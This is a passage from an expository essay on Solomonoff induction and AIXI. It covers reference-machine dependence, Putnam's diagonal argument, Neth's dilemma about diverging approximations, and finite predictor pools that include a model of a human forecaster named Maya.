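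Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider requiring short translators in both directions, but object that this only pushes the choice back to the reference machine. They also describe Markus Müller's attempt to avoid that choice by weighting each machine by how easily the others can simulate it. He looked for weights that would stay stable, but none exist.

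### Agents that act on their forecasts

The choice of reference machine matters more for an agent that acts than for one that only forecasts. Changing the machine changes a forecaster's number of errors by at most a constant, but Leike and Hutter show that AIXI, which chooses actions, has no such guarantee.

The construction starts with any policy that a program can follow, such as doing whatever Maya would do. It then defines a universal prior that gives most of its weight to a world that punishes deviation from that policy. As long as the agent follows the policy, this world behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture predicts. After a single deviation, it gives no reward, forever. Until the agent deviates, it would see the same evidence with or without this rule, so following the policy never gives it evidence against the rule.

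Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the prior gives the punishing world a weight of about 0.99. The agent expects a reward of 0.3 from copying Maya. Some other action is worth 0.9 under the ordinary mixture, but the agent multiplies this by roughly 0.01 and gets 0.009. It therefore copies Maya and never learns that other actions would not have been punished. It would deviate only if it expected copying her to yield less than about 0.01.

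This agent does everything Maya would do without sharing her reasons. She may be watering the garden because the tomatoes are dry, while the agent waters it for fear of losing all future reward. Nor does the policy have to be a good one. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward for each correctly predicted bit, and whose prior holds it to a policy that gets one bit in three right. A coin would do better. (An agent that cares only about its next reward is immune to such threats, and it does succeed at prediction.)

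### Neth's dilemma

So far the agents have been ideal. Neth's argument is about what happens when someone tries to build one.

Critics of Solomonoff induction object that its prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, and the standard reply is that agents with different machines converge. Critics also object that no program can compute the prior, and the standard reply is that programs can approximate it, for example by running candidate programs for a limited time and using the shortest one found. Neth argues that defenders cannot rely on both replies, because different approximations need not converge.

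Neth's argument depends on Putnam's proof that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Putnam builds the sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. Neth starts the sequence with 0 and adds another 0 whenever the predictor gives both symbols a probability of exactly one half.

Two tiny agents illustrate this. Their designers had time to give each only two predictors, with equal weights. One is the coin-flip predictor, which both agents share. The steady agent's other predictor assigns probability 1 to 0s forever, and the blip agent's assigns probability 1 to a 0, a 1, and then 0s forever.

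Putnam's method constructs a sequence that the steady agent can't learn. After the first 0, the agent gives a 1 a probability of 1/6, so the method makes the next symbol 1. This eliminates the agent's "0s forever" predictor. From then on the agent gives each symbol a probability of 1/2, and the rule for ties produces 0s. The blip agent can learn the resulting sequence, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. When the method is applied to the blip agent, that agent gives a 1 a probability of 5/6 after the first 0, so the next symbol is 0. The sequence then continues with 0s forever, which the steady agent can learn.

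If the steady agent gets the blip agent's pattern as a third predictor, again with equal weights, it will learn that sequence. But the method now produces another sequence that isn't on the list: 0, 0, 1, and then 0s forever.

If premise 1 is true, Putnam's argument applies to Maya too. A program could run her predictor and always produce the symbol she thinks less likely. She would never learn this sequence, although one sentence is enough to describe it. A built agent with "the opposite of what Maya expects" among its hypotheses would learn it. But that agent would fail to learn some other sequence, which Maya might happen to learn.

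(Putnam's own target was the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to give induction a formal logic. The same conflict between generality and computability persists when the probabilities attach to sentences instead of sequences. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, looked for a computable prior over a language that contains arithmetic. Their most natural weakening of the usual rules allows priors that arithmetic can define, but not computable ones.)

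### When approximations move apart

Neth assumes that each approximation is a program, because the point of approximating is to get usable answers. He also assumes that each gives a genuine probability distribution, because otherwise an agent using it would accept sets of bets that are sure to lose money. He doesn't assume any particular method of approximation.

By Putnam's argument, each approximation gives probability zero to some computable infinite sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then the Blackwell–Dubins condition fails. Neth also cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if the condition fails for one forecaster relative to another, the first must give positive probability to their opinions moving as far apart as possible while they watch the same data.

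The tiny agents do this. The steady agent initially gives an endless run of 0s a probability of one half. If the sequence is in fact all 0s, then after ten of them the steady agent gives the next 0 a probability of 0.9995, while the blip agent has stayed at 0.5 since the second 0. The steady agent grows ever more certain that the 0s will never stop, but the blip agent always gives this a probability of zero.

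This shows that convergence can fail, but not that it will fail for every pair of approximations people might build. Two agents that give positive weight to every predictor on the same list satisfy the condition in both directions, however much their weights differ. One could try to guarantee convergence by accepting only approximations that satisfy the condition with respect to each other. Neth replies that these would all rule out some of the same computable sequences, and that Solomonoff induction was attractive because it didn't rule out any.

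Neth also considers a defender who says that the uncomputable prior is what she really believes and the programs are just tools for reporting it, so it doesn't matter if they give different results. He doubts that anything physical can hold an uncomputable prior, though he says this depends on what it takes to have a prior, which he leaves open. His doubt fits well with premise 1, since someone who thinks a human's forecasts must be computable because brains are physical has little reason to exempt a machine.

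Premise 2 therefore holds for the ideal agent but not for any agent that someone could build. A built agent's list of hypotheses may omit the human predictor, and then no record of successful forecasts can give that predictor any weight.

### What is left of the ideal

Sterkenburg goes further than Neth and concludes that there can be no universal method of prediction. He considers the reply that the ideal forecasts are at least attainable, because a program can produce a series of estimates that converges to each one. But using those estimates requires deciding when one is good enough. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make it, the forecasts aren't attainable.

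Sterkenburg also thinks the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction is nearly empty. Any predictor that a program can carry out counts as an approximation for some choice of universal machine and time limit. Maya and the neighbour who disagrees with her are both approximations in this sense. He recommends accepting that every learning method has a bias and thinking hard about which bias to have.

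Li and Teng's newer results make the advice more specific by measuring how far an approximation is from the ideal. Their measure is the expected extra log loss, in bits, from using the approximation when the data follow the mixture's own probabilities. If this gap is 0.01 bits, the approximation's total squared error is at most 0.007 higher than the ideal agent's when averaged over all the processes on the list by weight.

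The approximation can do much worse on a single process. Suppose the mixture gives some opening string a probability of one in a million, and the approximation replaces the next 10,000 forecasts after it with coin flips. This adds at most 0.01 bits to the gap, because the opening is so improbable under the mixture. But if the observations start with that string and then follow a simple pattern, the approximation makes 10,000 useless forecasts. Li and Teng prove that the extra error can be as large as the gap divided by the process's weight, up to a constant factor. So if the observations follow Maya's forecasts and her predictor is a billion bits long, a small gap puts no useful limit on the extra error.

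Putnam's argument that no program can learn every computable sequence also limits where these results apply. Under Li and Teng's bound, a program whose gap from the universal mixture stayed finite over an endless future would learn every such sequence. Their guarantees can therefore hold for real programs over a fixed number of observations, or relative to a smaller mixture, but not relative to the universal mixture over an endless future. Li and Teng also find that measuring performance with a different reference machine can multiply the gap by 4 to the power of the number of bits needed to translate between the machines, or about 10¹²⁰ for 200 bits.

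### A finite list that includes the human

An agent with limited computing power can still have the guarantee given by the dominance bound, because the bound doesn't require a list of all computable predictors. Sterkenburg's version of the theorem makes explicit that it holds for any pool of predictors and every sequence. If the pool is finite and each predictor in it is a program that always answers, their weighted average is a program too.

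Suppose an agent runs a thousand predictors with equal weights, and one of them is a model of Maya. The agent's total log loss can exceed the model's by at most the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is about 6.9. With a million predictors, the limit is about 13.8. Both limits are far below the ideal agent's 693 million because the model's weight doesn't depend on the length of its program. If the observations are distributed as the model forecasts, Maya should expect at most about 44 disagreements as large as the one between 0.8 and 0.53 with the thousand-predictor agent, whereas the limit for the ideal agent is over four billion.

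Li and Teng suggest something similar for trained predictors. If the designers reserve a fixed share of the training data for an important but rare kind of problem, the guarantee for such problems depends on that share rather than on how rare they were.

The bound applies to the model of Maya, though, and the model may not match her. Suppose she gives right answers a probability of 0.8, the model gives them 0.75, and 80 per cent of the answers are right. The model then loses an average of 0.007 more than she does per forecast. After a thousand forecasts the extra loss is 7.0, slightly more than the constant, and it keeps growing. If she is available, the designers can avoid this by having her announce a forecast before each observation and putting her announcements on the list in place of the model.

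Like any program, this agent has a sequence it can't learn, but Maya's model can't learn it either. By the same reasoning as in the game against the hypercomputer, her model can outscore coin flips on that sequence by no more than the constant in the bound, which is 6.9 for a list of a thousand hypotheses. A built agent that includes a faithful model of Maya may fail to learn many patterns, but it won't permanently miss one that she can find.
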